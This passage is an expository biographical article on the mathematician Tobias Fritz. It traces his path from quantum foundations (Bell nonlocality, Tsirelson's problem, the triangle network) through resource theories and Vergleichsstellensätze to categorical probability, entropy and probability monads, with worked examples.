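# Tobias Fritz: from quantum foundations to categorical probability

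## Education, posts and first papers

Tobias Fritz is a mathematician at the University of Innsbruck in Austria, best known for developing Markov categories, an axiomatic language for probability and statistics. Since Andrei Kolmogorov's work in the 1930s, probability theory has normally rested on measure theory, the study of how to assign sizes to sets. The theory of Markov categories instead starts with processes that have random outputs and rules for running them one after another or side by side. Theorems then follow from the rules, whatever the processes consist of. In the abstract of a colloquium talk, *Probability theory without measure theory* (Universität Augsburg, 2026), Fritz likens measure theory to machine code and Markov categories to a high-level programming language. He presents Markov categories as a complement to measure theory.

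He came to this subject from quantum physics. Much of his early work is about which statistics a quantum experiment can produce, but as a doctoral student he also wrote about probability in the language of categories, ten years before his main paper on Markov categories in 2019.

### Training and posts

Fritz wrote a Master's thesis at the University of Münster in 2007 and revised part of it as *Categories of Fractions Revisited* (2008). He took his doctorate in Bonn, in the graduate programme of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics. The University of Bonn accepted his thesis, *Contributions to Quantum Probability*, on 25 June 2010. Matilde Marcolli, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology and Bonn, supervised it, and Sergio Albeverio was the second referee. In the acknowledgements, Fritz mentions a research visit to Dirk Oliver Theis in Magdeburg and another to Andreas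 Winter at the Centre for Quantum Technologies in Singapore.

He went on to ICFO, a photonics research institute in Castelldefels near Barcelona. ICFO's *People* page lists him, without dates, as a former postdoctoral researcher in Antonio Acín's group. The revised text of his paper on fractions has an ICFO address, and the journal version came out in 2011, so he was probably there around that time. His next known address is the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Waterloo, Ontario, which appears on a paper for a 2013 conference whose proceedings came out in 2014.

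Fritz's posts after this are harder to date. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Tobias Fritz* entry lists one doctoral student, Paolo Perrone, who graduated from Leipzig University in 2018. A post at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, which is in Leipzig, would explain the connection. But the entry covers only Perrone's degree, and the undated profile in the Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* belongs to the Bonn institute. The dates of a Leipzig post, and whether Fritz returned to Perimeter after it, remain unconfirmed.

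The record is clear again from 2020. In June 2020, Fritz, Rory Lucyshyn-Wright and Perrone announced an online workshop in a blog post, *Categorical Probability and Statistics 2020*. In the comments, the category theorist Tom Leinster congratulated Fritz on a tenure-track position in Innsbruck's algebra group, which was to begin that autumn. The course list on Universität Innsbruck's *Teaching* page begins with Algebra 1 in the winter of 2020/21. Most of the later courses are also in algebra or category theory, though he has taught the history and philosophy of mathematics four times.

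In 2025 Fritz was a candidate for habilitation, the procedure by which an Austrian university certifies that someone is qualified for a professorship. The candidate submits a thesis, and outside experts report on it. Universität Innsbruck (2025) announced in its gazette of 19 February that the thesis and reports of Fritz, then an assistant professor, were open for inspection, with comments due by 6 March. The Austrian Science Fund, FWF, lists the thesis under 2025 as *Vergleichsstellensätze for preordered semirings and their applications*, a work of algebra about comparing elements of ordered structures. The gazette notice was published during the procedure, so it doesn't show whether he passed. By May 2026 Universität Augsburg listed him as "Professor Dr.", which is consistent with a successful habilitation but doesn't establish his exact rank.

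### Categories and fractions

Fritz's earliest papers are in category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows, or morphisms, between them. If one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow. Composition is associative, and each object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Sets and functions form a category, as do vector spaces and linear maps.

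The 2008 paper deals with categories in which some arrows "morally" ought to have an inverse but lack one. One can always add the missing inverses formally, much as one extends the whole numbers to fractions. An arrow of the enlarged category is then a string of any number of old arrows and new inverses, and it may be hard to tell when two strings are equal. Pierre Gabriel and Michel Zisman had given conditions under which every string reduces to a single fraction *w*⁻¹*f*, where *w* is one of the arrows to be inverted.

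One of these conditions concerns cancellation. If *f*₁*w* = *f*₂*w* for some *w* in the class, then the class must also contain a *w*′ with *w*′*f*₁ = *w*′*f*₂. Nigel Higson, who needed fractions for work on operator algebras, had used a condition that looks weaker, in which *w*′ can come from a larger class that also includes arrows with a left inverse. Fritz proved that, given the other conditions, the two versions are equivalent. For every *w*′ in Higson's larger class there is an arrow *k* such that *kw*′ lies in the original class, so *kw*′ can replace *w*′. He called this the only new result in the paper. The rest is exposition, with every proof written out.

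### Stochastic matrices

Fritz turned to probability in *A presentation of the category of stochastic matrices* (2009). The objects of this category are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, each standing for a set with that many elements. An arrow from *m* to *n* is a matrix of nonnegative numbers with *n* rows and *m* columns, where each column sums to 1. Column *j* holds the probabilities of the *n* outputs when the input is *j*. A Markov kernel assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs, so stochastic matrices are the Markov kernels between finite sets.

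Composition is matrix multiplication. Suppose a bit, 0 or 1, passes through a noisy channel *A* and then through a second noisy channel *B*:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.2\\0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad BA=\begin{pmatrix}0.67&0.46\\0.33&0.54\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left entry of *BA* is the probability that a 0 comes out as a 0. The bit may stay 0 through both channels, with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, or flip and flip back, with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which gives a total of 0.67. Each column of the product again sums to 1, so the product is an arrow of the same category. The order matters, since the same entry would be 0.69 with *B* first. Probabilists call this sum over intermediate states the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. For a continuous range of intermediate states, an integral replaces the sum, and the usual treatment then requires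 measure theory.

The category is also symmetric monoidal, which means that processes can run in parallel as well as in sequence, and that neighbouring processes can swap places. For the monoidal product, the operation that places arrows side by side, Fritz uses the block-diagonal matrix with *A* in one corner, *B* in the opposite corner and zeros elsewhere. This matrix describes a single token that sits either in one of *A*'s positions or in one of *B*'s.

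That choice separates the paper from his later work, where combining two systems means considering both at once. For a coin and a die, the 2009 product gives 2 + 6 = 8 positions for one token, while a toss and a throw have 2 × 6 = 12 joint outcomes. Markov categories require the joint version. The 2009 paper therefore already has the arrows of the simplest Markov category, but it combines systems differently.

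String diagrams are drawings used to calculate in a monoidal category, with wires standing for objects and boxes for arrows. Fritz drew his from top to bottom, with one strand for each element of the set, and built every diagram from four kinds of pieces.

| Piece | Effect on the strands | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Branching, with a number λ from 0 to 1 | One strand splits; the token goes left with probability λ | A column with entries λ and 1 − λ |
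| Merging | Two strands become one | A row with entries 1 and 1 |
| Crossing | Two strands swap places | The 2 × 2 matrix that exchanges the entries |
| Start | A strand begins with no input | The matrix with one row and no columns |

Drawing the channel *A* takes three steps. First, the left strand branches with λ = 0.9 and the right strand with λ = 0.2, which gives four strands. Next, the middle two strands cross, so that both routes to output 0 lie on the left and both routes to output 1 lie on the right, and then each pair merges.

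Many diagrams represent the same matrix, and the point of the paper is to give a complete list of rules for passing between them, which Fritz stated as twelve numbered relations. One says that a strand that branches and immediately merges again is just a strand. Another says that branching with λ and then crossing is the same as branching with 1 − λ. The most intricate relation concerns repeated branching. Splitting a strand in half, and then its left half in half again, gives weights ¼, ¼ and ½. Splitting off ¼ first and then dividing the remaining ¾ in the ratio 1 to 2 gives the same weights. In general, branching with λ and then, on the left, with μ equals branching with λμ and then, on the right, with λ(1 − μ)/(1 − λμ).

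He proves that two diagrams represent the same stochastic matrix exactly when these relations turn one into the other. The proof begins with single-input diagrams. The relations remove every merging and crossing from these, leaving a cascade of branchings that each split off one output. For the distribution 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, the cascade first branches with λ = 0.5 and then sends 0.6 of the remainder to the second output. The distribution determines the numbers in the cascade except where no probability is left to divide, and there the relations make all choices equivalent. A matrix with several columns needs one cascade per column, followed by a merging of the corresponding outputs. Most of the work in the paper is showing that this last step respects the relations.

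Mathematicians still work on presentations of this kind. *Convex Biproducts, Stochastic Matrices and Tape Diagrams* (2026) gives generators and equations for a wider family of categories of stochastic matrices, one for each starting category.

### Convex spaces

Fritz wanted the relations in order to describe mixing as an algebraic structure. Category theorists can encode a kind of algebraic structure, such as a group, as a category called its Lawvere theory, whose arrows are the operations available in that structure. Reversing the arrows of the category of stochastic matrices turns a branching, which took one strand to two, into an operation that takes two elements and returns a mixture of them, and the relations between diagrams become the laws of mixing.

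In *Convex Spaces I* (2009) he turned these laws into a definition. A convex space is a set with an operation λ*x* + (1 − λ)*y* for every λ between 0 and 1, subject to four laws:

- If *x* has weight 0, the result is *y*.
- Mixing *x* with itself gives *x*.
- Exchanging *x* and *y* exchanges their weights.
- Mixtures of three elements may be regrouped, by the same formula as for repeated branching.

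The motive came from physics. In general probabilistic theories, a state represents an observer's information about a system, and states can be mixed like statistical ensembles. Theorists usually placed the set of states inside a vector space. Fritz objected that this space had no physical meaning and served only to define the mixtures, so he described mixing without it.

The abstract definition includes examples that cannot be embedded in a vector space. Suppose an observer records only the set of possible outcomes. Mixing two such sets, with any weights strictly between 0 and 1, gives their union, and this operation satisfies all four laws. But an equal mixture of {rain} and {rain, sun} is {rain, sun}, whereas the midpoint of two distinct points in a vector space is always a third point. Structures of this type are semilattices. Fritz described them as "possibilistic" and convex subsets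 of vector spaces as probabilistic, and used convex spaces as a common framework for both.

The idea turned out to be old. Marshall Stone had axiomatized convex combinations decades before, Walter Neumann had distinguished the vector-space examples from the semilattices, and Stanley Gudder had applied the idea to the foundations of quantum mechanics. Tadeusz Świrszcz's work already covered the whole section where Fritz developed his definition. Fritz later added a prominent note at the top of the manuscript, calling it "secondary literature without original contributions" and asking readers to cite the earlier authors. The original introduction remains below the note, including the claim that nobody had yet proposed such a generalization. Fritz knew of at least some of this work by 2010, since in the abstract of his doctoral thesis he credits the concept to Stone and presents the link with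 probability distributions as a new proof of Świrszcz's result.

Other researchers used the manuscript anyway. *Formal Adventures in Convex and Conical Spaces* (2020), which develops the theory in the proof-checking software Coq, takes its definition of a convex space from Fritz.

### The doctoral thesis

Both papers from early 2009 became chapters of the thesis, after three chapters on quantum theory. The subjects overlap, since one of the quantum chapters replaces the probabilities of physics with the labels "possible" and "impossible", the same distinction that semilattices introduce into convex spaces.

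The opening chapter is also a separate paper, *On the existence of quantum representations for two dichotomic measurements* (2009). An experimenter has a black box and two measurements, *a* and *b*, each with the outcomes 0 and 1. Performing either measurement twice in a row gives the same result both times. The experimenter can alternate between them as often as desired and tabulate the probabilities of the results. Fritz found a complete set of conditions for which tables a quantum system could produce. One condition is that the probability of a sequence of results may depend only on which measurement came first, the first result, the length of the sequence and how many times the result switches between 0 and 1.

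In one special case, an experimenter measures *a*, then *b*, then *a* again, and keeps only the runs in which the two results for *a* differ. Quantum mechanics then gives each outcome of *b* a probability of exactly ½, whatever the system and its initial state. This is because different results for *a* correspond to perpendicular states, so the amplitudes of the two routes between them, one through each outcome of *b*, must add up to zero. The two amplitudes therefore have the same size, and since the squared size of an amplitude gives a probability, the two outcomes are equally likely.

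Fritz also proved that every conceivable table of probabilities for the box has a model in some general probabilistic theory, so the ½ is a feature of quantum mechanics and does not follow from the measurement's repeatability alone. He suggested a high-precision experiment to look for deviations from it.

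## Quantum nonlocality and resource theories

Fritz's thesis began with one experimenter and one box. In his next papers, he studied which correlations between the results of experimenters in different places have a classical explanation.

### Bell's theorem

Suppose a source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob. Alice chooses a measurement *x* and gets a result *a*, while Bob chooses *y* and gets *b*. Over many rounds they can estimate *p*(*a*,*b*|*x*,*y*), the probability of the two results given the two choices. Perhaps both particles left the source with shared instructions λ, and each result depends only on λ and on the choice made at that end. The probabilities then have the form

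$$p(a,b|x,y)=\sum_{\lambda}p(\lambda)\,p(a|x,\lambda)\,p(b|y,\lambda).$$

John Bell proved in 1964 that quantum mechanics predicts correlations that do not fit this form. Physicists call them nonlocal.

The best-known test is CHSH, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. Alice and Bob have two measurements each, numbered 0 and 1, and every result is +1 or −1. Writing *E*(*x*,*y*) for the average of the product *ab*, they compute

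$$S=E(0,0)+E(0,1)+E(1,0)-E(1,1).$$

Suppose λ fixes the results *a*₀, *a*₁, *b*₀ and *b*₁ of all four measurements. The sum is then *a*₀(*b*₀ + *b*₁) + *a*₁(*b*₀ − *b*₁). One bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the sum is 2 or −2, and its average over λ cannot exceed 2. Adding randomness at either end doesn't raise this limit, because that randomness can be included in λ. With entangled particles *S* can reach 2√2, about 2.83, and Boris Tsirelson proved that quantum mechanics allows no more.

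### Tsirelson's problem

Quantum theory has two ways to express that Alice and Bob are separate. In the tensor-product model, each has a Hilbert space of possible states, and the joint system's space is the tensor product of the two. In the commuting-operator model, they share a single Hilbert space, and the only requirement is that Alice's operators commute with Bob's, so the order of their measurements makes no difference. Every tensor-product model is also a commuting-operator model.

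Tsirelson stated in 1993 that the tensor-product and commuting-operator models give the same correlations. When Miguel Navascués, Stefano Pironio and Antonio Acín later asked him for the proof, he found that he had one only for finite-dimensional spaces. The general question of whether tensor-product models can approximate every commuting-operator correlation arbitrarily closely became known as Tsirelson's problem.

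In *Tsirelson's Problem and Kirchberg's Conjecture*, Fritz (2010) pointed out that the problem matters even to people who never use infinite-dimensional spaces. Most known examples of quantum correlations use tensor products, whereas most upper bounds assume only that the operators commute. If the two models differ, the examples never reach the bounds.

Fritz connected the problem to C∗-algebras, which are algebras of operators on a Hilbert space. A measurement with *m* outcomes corresponds to *m* projections *P*₁, …, *P*ₘ that sum to the identity. He packed these into a single operator,

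$$U=\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{2\pi i j/m}P_j,$$

whose *m*-th power is the identity. If Alice has *k* measurements, she has *k* such operators with no further relations between them. Every possible laboratory for Alice is then a representation of one universal C∗-algebra, and Bob has a copy of the same algebra. So a question about all Hilbert spaces, all states and all measurements becomes a question about one object.

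Two C∗-algebras can have several tensor products, ranging from a minimal one to a maximal one. Fritz showed that the minimal product of Alice's and Bob's algebras describes the tensor-product correlations and their limits, and that the maximal product describes the commuting-operator correlations. In 1993, Eberhard Kirchberg had conjectured that the minimal and maximal products agree for a particular algebra built from the free group on two generators. Fritz proved that Kirchberg's conjecture implies that the two models agree for every two-party Bell experiment.

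Marius Junge, Miguel Navascués, Carlos Palazuelos and three co-authors also proved the same implication in *Connes' embedding problem and Tsirelson's problem* (2010), which came out on the same day as the first version of Fritz's paper. Both papers also include a converse for an enlarged version of Tsirelson's problem. In Fritz's version, Alice and Bob's measurements steer the state of a third party's system. Narutaka Ozawa later proved the converse for the original problem, and *The Connes-Kirchberg Problem and infinite-dimensional phenomena in quantum information theory* (2025) credits the full equivalence to Kirchberg, Fritz, Junge and colleagues, and Ozawa.

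In his paper, Fritz also returned to repeated measurements, which he had studied in his thesis. He gave an example in which Alice and Bob's correlations have a local model if each measures once, but not if they measure several times in a row.

Fritz hoped that physics might help settle Kirchberg's conjecture. Finding a commuting-operator correlation that violates a principle known to hold for all tensor-product correlations would refute it. The refutation came from computer science in 2020, when Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that MIP∗ = RE. MIP∗ is the class of problems for which a verifier with limited computing power can check a "yes" by questioning provers who share entanglement but can't communicate. RE is the class for which a computer search eventually confirms every "yes", and it contains undecidable problems such as whether a given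 program ever halts. It follows that no algorithm can approximate the provers' best success rate for every such questioning game.

If the two models agreed, such an algorithm would exist: it would search ever larger finite-dimensional strategies for lower bounds and use the commuting-operator model to compute upper bounds, until the bounds nearly met. No such algorithm exists, so the models disagree, and by the implication that both Fritz and Junge's group had proved, Kirchberg's conjecture is false. Kirchberg had shown that his conjecture is equivalent to a positive answer to Alain Connes's embedding problem, a question about approximating infinite-dimensional algebras by finite matrices, so the answer to that problem is negative. Vidick's slides for a talk, *MIP∗ = RE and Tsirelson's problem*, list Fritz's 2011 conference talk on the subject among the earlier work.

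### The triangle

Bell's theorem assumes that the choices *x* and *y* are independent of λ, since otherwise the source could prepare instructions to suit the measurements. This assumption, which physicists often call "free will", is only implicit in the formula for the local model. In a talk at the Perimeter Institute, *Bell's Theorem and Bayesian Networks* (2012), Fritz called it "mysterious" and proposed to replace it with the independence of several sources.

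He carried this out in *Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2012), building on an idea of Cyril Branciard, Denis Rosset, Nicolas Gisin and Stefano Pironio. In these experiments, each party receives systems from one or more sources and performs one fixed measurement, so nobody has to make a choice. Fritz argued that independence of sources has a clear physical meaning, while free choice needs an observer partly outside the theory. Source independence can also be doubted, because the pasts of any two sources overlap and a contrived theory can always correlate them.

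The smallest interesting case is a triangle. Alice, Bob and Charlie sit at the corners, and each pair shares a source. In a classical model the sources send independent random messages: λ goes to Alice and Bob, μ to Bob and Charlie, and ν to Alice and Charlie. The joint distribution of the outputs is then

$$p(a,b,c)=\sum_{\lambda,\mu,\nu}p(\lambda)\,p(\mu)\,p(\nu)\;p(a|\lambda,\nu)\,p(b|\lambda,\mu)\,p(c|\mu,\nu).$$

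Fritz hid a CHSH test inside this triangle:

1. The source between Alice and Charlie sends both of them the same random bit *x*. The source between Bob and Charlie sends both of them the same random bit *y*.
2. The source between Alice and Bob sends an entangled pair.
3. Alice uses *x* to select her CHSH measurement, obtains *a* and announces (*x*,*a*). Bob does the same with *y* and announces (*y*,*b*).
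4. Charlie announces (*x*,*y*).

Now suppose a classical model reproduces the statistics. Charlie's copy of *x* always matches Alice's, although he receives nothing from λ, the source between Alice and Bob. If Alice's bit depended on λ, he could not match it every time. So *x* is independent of λ, and so is *y*. Charlie's output thus guarantees the independence that free choice of settings guarantees in an ordinary Bell test. For a fixed λ, Alice's and Bob's outputs depend on separate, independent sources. The probabilities for *a* and *b* given *x* and *y* therefore have Bell's local form, and *S* is at most 2. But the entangled pair gives 2√2, so no classical model exists.

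The step about matching follows from an inequality. Write *H*(*a*) for the entropy of *a*, its uncertainty in bits, and *I*(*a*:*b*) for the number of bits *a* and *b* have in common. In every classical triangle

$$I(a:b)+I(a:c)\le H(a).$$

If *a* and *c* always agree, then *I*(*a*:*c*) = *H*(*a*), and nothing is left for *b*.

The inequality is also useful outside physics. In a classical triangle, each pair of quantities can share a cause, but no cause is common to all three. A violation is therefore evidence of a cause common to all three, such as the parent language of three related languages. Bastian Steudel and Nihat Ay already had a test of this kind, *H*(*a*) + *H*(*b*) + *H*(*c*) > 2*H*(*abc*). Fritz's condition, *H*(*a*) + *H*(*b*) + *H*(*c*) > *H*(*ab*) + *H*(*ac*), holds in more cases. For example, if *a* and *b* are identical fair bits and *c* is a copy that is wrong 15% of the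 time, the left side of both inequalities is 3. The right side is about 3.22 in Steudel and Ay's test, which therefore misses the common cause, and about 2.61 in Fritz's, which detects it.

Fritz was surprised that one entangled source is enough, but the example did not satisfy him. It still amounts to a Bell test, and it needs perfect agreement with Charlie, which no experiment achieves. He asked for an example whose proof does not rest on Bell's theorem. *Causal Networks and Freedom of Choice in Bell's Theorem* (2021) credits this mapping of Bell correlations onto the triangle as the first proof that the triangle can support nonclassical correlations, and extends it to Bell tests in which the settings depend partly on the source. The photon experiment in *Experimental quantum triangle network nonlocality with an AlGaAs multiplexed entangled photon source* (2024) matched Charlie's bits with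 Alice's and Bob's in the same way, and its analysis allows for some correlation between the sources. The classical triangle has not yet been completely described, even with two possible outputs per party. For that case, *Local models and Bell inequalities for the minimal triangle network* (2025) gives a conjectured list of inequalities, inferred from an exhaustive search for classical models.

*Beyond Bell's Theorem II* (2014) extends Fritz's framework to any directed acyclic graph, a loop-free diagram of causes and effects. Sources, choices of setting and measurements become events in the graph.

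Deciding whether a given distribution fits such a graph is hard, and in 2016 Elie Wolfe, Robert Spekkens and Fritz introduced a general method for it, the inflation technique. One supposes that a model exists, copies its parts and rewires them. Suppose all three parties in the triangle output the same fair coin toss. The model can be rewired so that Charlie's message from the source he shared with Alice comes from a fresh copy of that source instead. This doesn't change the joint distribution of Alice's and Bob's outputs, or of Bob's and Charlie's, so each pair still agrees and Alice's output must always equal Charlie's. But Alice and Charlie no longer share a source, and two independent fair coins agree only half the time, so no such model exists. This argument never sends one message to two copies of a party, so it also rules out models with quantum sources, whose signals cannot be duplicated.

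### Resources and catalysts

Entanglement makes some tasks possible that shared randomness doesn't, so physicists treat it as a resource and ask what else it can be converted into. Chemists ask the same about substances, and engineers about heat and work. In 2014 Bob Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens gave these questions a common form, using symmetric monoidal categories. The objects are resources, and the arrows are the conversions that use up no other resources. Composing arrows means carrying out one conversion after another, and the monoidal product puts resources side by side.

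Often it only matters whether a conversion exists. In 2015 Fritz therefore reduced the category to an ordered commutative monoid, which is a set with an addition and an order. Write *a* ≥ *b* if some free process turns *a* into *b*, and *a* + *b* for having both. If *a* ≥ *b*, then *a* + *c* ≥ *b* + *c*, since one can convert *a* and leave *c* alone. Two further notions are easy to define in this language:

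- A catalyst for turning *a* into *b* is a resource *c* with *a* + *c* ≥ *b* + *c*, in a case where *a* ≥ *b* fails. The process needs *c* and gives it back.
- The asymptotic rate from *a* to *b* is the largest ratio *m*/*n* that one can reach or approach by turning *n* copies of *a* into *m* copies of *b*.

A 1999 example by Daniel Jonathan and Martin Plenio illustrates both. Two people share an entangled state, described by a list of probabilities. Each may operate on their own half, and they may talk by telephone. Michael Nielsen proved that they can turn a state with list *p* into one with list *q* exactly when *q* majorizes *p*, meaning that for every *k*, the sum of the *k* largest entries of *p* is at most the sum of the *k* largest entries of *q*.

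A state with list *p* = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) cannot be converted into one with list *q* = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0). The running totals are 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 1 for *p* and 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 for *q*, and the second total is larger for *p*. If the two people borrow a second entangled state with list (0.6, 0.4), the list for the combined state contains every product of an entry from one list with an entry from the other. In decreasing order, the products are 0.24, 0.24, 0.16, 0.16, 0.06, 0.06, 0.04, 0.04 for *p* and 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0, 0 for *q*.

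| Running total after | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* with catalyst | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1 |
| *q* with catalyst | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The totals for *p* never exceed those for *q*, so the conversion works, and the borrowed state comes back unchanged.

Having several copies can also help. Two copies of *p* do not convert into two copies of *q*, because the fourth running total is 0.64 for the copies of *p* and 0.625 for those of *q*. Three copies of *p* do convert into three of *q* without a catalyst, so the asymptotic rate is at least 1. Entropy limits the rate from above, because it never increases in these conversions and adds up over copies. Since *p* has about 1.72 bits and *q* has 1.5, the rate is at most about 1.15.

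### The comparison theorems

Searching for a catalyst by trial and error is hopeless in general, and so is checking every number of copies. Fritz wanted tests on the single resources *x* and *y* that would show whether a catalyst or a large enough number of copies exists.

For this he used preordered semirings. A semiring has addition and multiplication but need not have subtraction, and in a preordered semiring the order must be compatible with both operations. Multiplying two lists of numbers means taking all products of an entry from one with an entry from the other, as in the table, and adding them means putting one list after the other. His 2009 category of stochastic matrices combined systems only by this kind of addition.

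Addition explains how copies and catalysts are related. In the example, three copies of *p* convert into three of *q*, which in the semiring is *p*³ ≤ *q*³. Let *c* = *p*² + *pq* + *q*². Then

$$cp=p^3+p^2q+pq^2\;\le\;q^3+p^2q+pq^2=cq,$$

so *c*, rescaled so that its entries sum to 1, is a catalyst for a single copy. It has 37 nonzero entries where Jonathan and Plenio's has two, but this recipe works in any preordered semiring.

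The tests are monotone homomorphisms, which are maps φ that assign a number to each element and preserve order, sums and products. For some of these maps the numbers are "tropical", which means that taking the maximum replaces addition. If *cx* ≤ *cy*, then φ(*c*)φ(*x*) ≤ φ(*c*)φ(*y*), and cancelling φ(*c*) when it is positive gives φ(*x*) ≤ φ(*y*). The same inequality follows from *xⁿ* ≤ *yⁿ*. So if φ(*x*) > φ(*y*), neither a catalyst *c* with φ(*c*) positive nor extra copies can make the comparison hold.

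The harder direction is the subject of *Abstract Vergleichsstellensätze for preordered semifields and semirings I* (2020). Fritz formed the word "Vergleichsstellensatz" from the German *vergleichen*, to compare, on the model of the Positivstellensätze, classical theorems about when an algebraic expression is positive. His theorem assumes 1 ≥ 0 and an element *u* whose powers eventually outgrow every other element. Suppose φ(*x*) < φ(*y*) for every monotone homomorphism into the nonnegative real or tropical numbers. Then:

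- There is a nonzero *c* with *cx* ≤ *cy*.
- If the powers of *y* also outgrow everything, then *xⁿ* ≤ *yⁿ* for all sufficiently large *n*.

If some of the inequalities are only φ(*x*) ≤ φ(*y*), a weaker conclusion still holds. For every ε > 0 and large *n*, *xⁿ* is at most *yⁿ* times roughly εn factors of *u*. Volker Strassen had proved a theorem of this kind while studying how fast computers can multiply matrices. His theorem is the special case *u* = 2, where fixed multiples of 1 bound every nonzero element from above and below.

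The assumption 1 ≥ 0 fails for probability distributions under majorization. Majorization only compares lists with the same total, so it never compares a distribution with the empty list, which is the zero of the semiring. In *Abstract Vergleichsstellensätze for preordered semifields and semirings II* (2021), Fritz dropped the assumption, which required a new kind of test. For majorization, the old tests include the power sums Σ*pᵢ*^α with α > 1. At α = 2 these are 0.34 for *p* and 0.375 for *q*, which is the right order. The tropical test takes the largest entry and gives 0.4 and 0.5. But at α = 1 the power sum is the total probability, which is 1 for both, so a strict inequality is impossible. Fritz therefore also compares the slopes of the power sums at α = 1. Each slope is the negative of the entropy, which is 1.72 bits for *p* and 1.5 bits for *q*. Algebraists call such a slope a derivation,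 because it obeys the product rule.

Random walks show the same pattern. The question is when, for every threshold, the sum of many independent steps of one kind is more likely to exceed it than the sum of equally many steps of another kind. The tests compare the average of *e*^(*tX*) for the two kinds, where *X* is a single step. At *t* = 0 this average is always 1, and its slope is the mean step.

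In 2023 Fritz, Muhammad Usman Farooq, Erkka Haapasalo and Marco Tomamichel applied the theorems to statistics. Think of an experiment as a matrix with one column for each hypothesis, which lists the probabilities of the outcomes if that hypothesis is true. One matrix majorizes another if a single stochastic matrix turns every column of the first into the matching column of the second. A statistician with data from the first experiment can then simulate the second without knowing which hypothesis is true, so the first is at least as informative. Large samples correspond to many copies of each experiment. For matrices without zeros, the main tests are sums of the form

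$$\sum_i p_1(i)^{\alpha_1}\cdots p_d(i)^{\alpha_d},\qquad \alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_d=1,$$

where *p*₁, …, *p_d* are the columns. As *All you need is log* (2026) notes, these theorems settle large-sample and catalytic comparisons up to the strictness of the inequalities, so ties can remain open. They also don't tell a statistician how large the sample must be.

Other researchers have extended the method. *Multivariate majorization of continuous statistical experiments* (2026) applies it to experiments with a continuous range of outcomes, and *Conditions for Large-Sample Majorization of Pairs of Flat States* (2025) applies it to quantum states whose nonzero eigenvalues are all equal. *A complete characterisation of conditional entropies* (2026) uses the large-sample theorem to classify measures of how uncertain an observer who knows one variable remains about another.

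Fritz's 2025 habilitation thesis is probably based on the two algebra papers and their uses in probability and information theory, judging by the title that FWF lists.

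## The move to categorical probability, 2011 to 2020

While working on nonlocality and resource theories, Fritz continued to combine probability with category theory, as he had first done in 2009.

### Entropy as lost information

In 2011 he wrote about entropy with John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, and Tom Leinster. The Shannon entropy of a probability distribution *p* on a finite set is

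$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

and many theorems derive this formula from plausible requirements on a measure of uncertainty. Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011), in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, placed the requirements on processes instead of on distributions.

A process here is a function *f* that turns outcomes with distribution *p* into outcomes with distribution *q*. One example is rolling a die and recording only whether the number is even or odd. Such a function adds no randomness and may merge outcomes, so it can lose information but not create any. Baez and colleagues looked for a number *F*(*f*) ≥ 0 to measure the loss, under these conditions:

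- If a process has two stages, the losses at the two stages add up.
- If a coin with probability λ decides between processes *f* and *g*, the loss is λ*F*(*f*) + (1 − λ)*F*(*g*).
- A small change in the probabilities changes the loss only slightly.

They proved that the only such measures are

$$F(f)=c\,\bigl(H(p)-H(q)\bigr),$$

where the constant *c* ≥ 0 sets the unit. A fair die has about 2.58 bits of entropy and its parity has 1 bit, so recording only the parity loses 1.58 bits. Forgetting the parity too loses the remaining bit.

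The logarithm follows from the conditions, although none of them includes it. Let *I*(*p*) be the loss when a process merges all outcomes into one. Merging everything at once loses as much as first applying *f* and then merging the rest, so *F*(*f*) = *I*(*p*) − *I*(*q*). Let φ(*n*) be the value of *I* for *n* equally likely outcomes. A fair choice among *nm* outcomes can be made by choosing fairly among *m* groups and then among the *n* members of the chosen group, so φ(*nm*) = φ(*n*) + φ(*m*). Together with continuity, this implies that φ is a multiple of the logarithm. The full argument uses an older characterization of entropy by Faddeev.

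In *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy* (2014), Baez and Fritz went on to study relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Later work, such as *The information loss of a stochastic map* (2021), studies processes that add randomness.

### Distributions as limits of samples

Fritz next approached probability through monads, which category theorists had used for this since the work of William Lawvere and Michèle Giry. A probability monad sends each space *X* to a space *PX* of probability distributions on *X*, and has a rule for averaging distributions over distributions. For example, a bag may hold two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with a 60% chance. Drawing a coin at random gives a distribution over distributions, which averages to a 40% chance of heads.

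Fritz and Perrone (2017), in *A Probability Monad as the Colimit of Spaces of Finite Samples*, built a monad of this kind for complete metric spaces, which are spaces with a distance and no missing limit points. Their starting point is the idea that a distribution is an idealized finite sample. The construction has three steps:

1. Take all samples of *n* points from *X*, ignoring their order. To measure the distance between two samples, pair up their points so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. The samples {0, 1} and {0, 3} on the number line are at distance 1, because pairing 0 with 0 and 1 with 3 gives (0 + 2)/2.
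2. Identify each sample with its repetitions. The sample {0, 0, 1, 1} has the same relative frequencies as {0, 1}, and repetition doesn't change distances. Samples of every size now lie in one space.
3. Add the missing limits. No finite sample of coin tosses has a proportion of heads equal to 1/√2, but 7 out of 10, 71 out of 100 and 707 out of 1000 come closer and closer to it.

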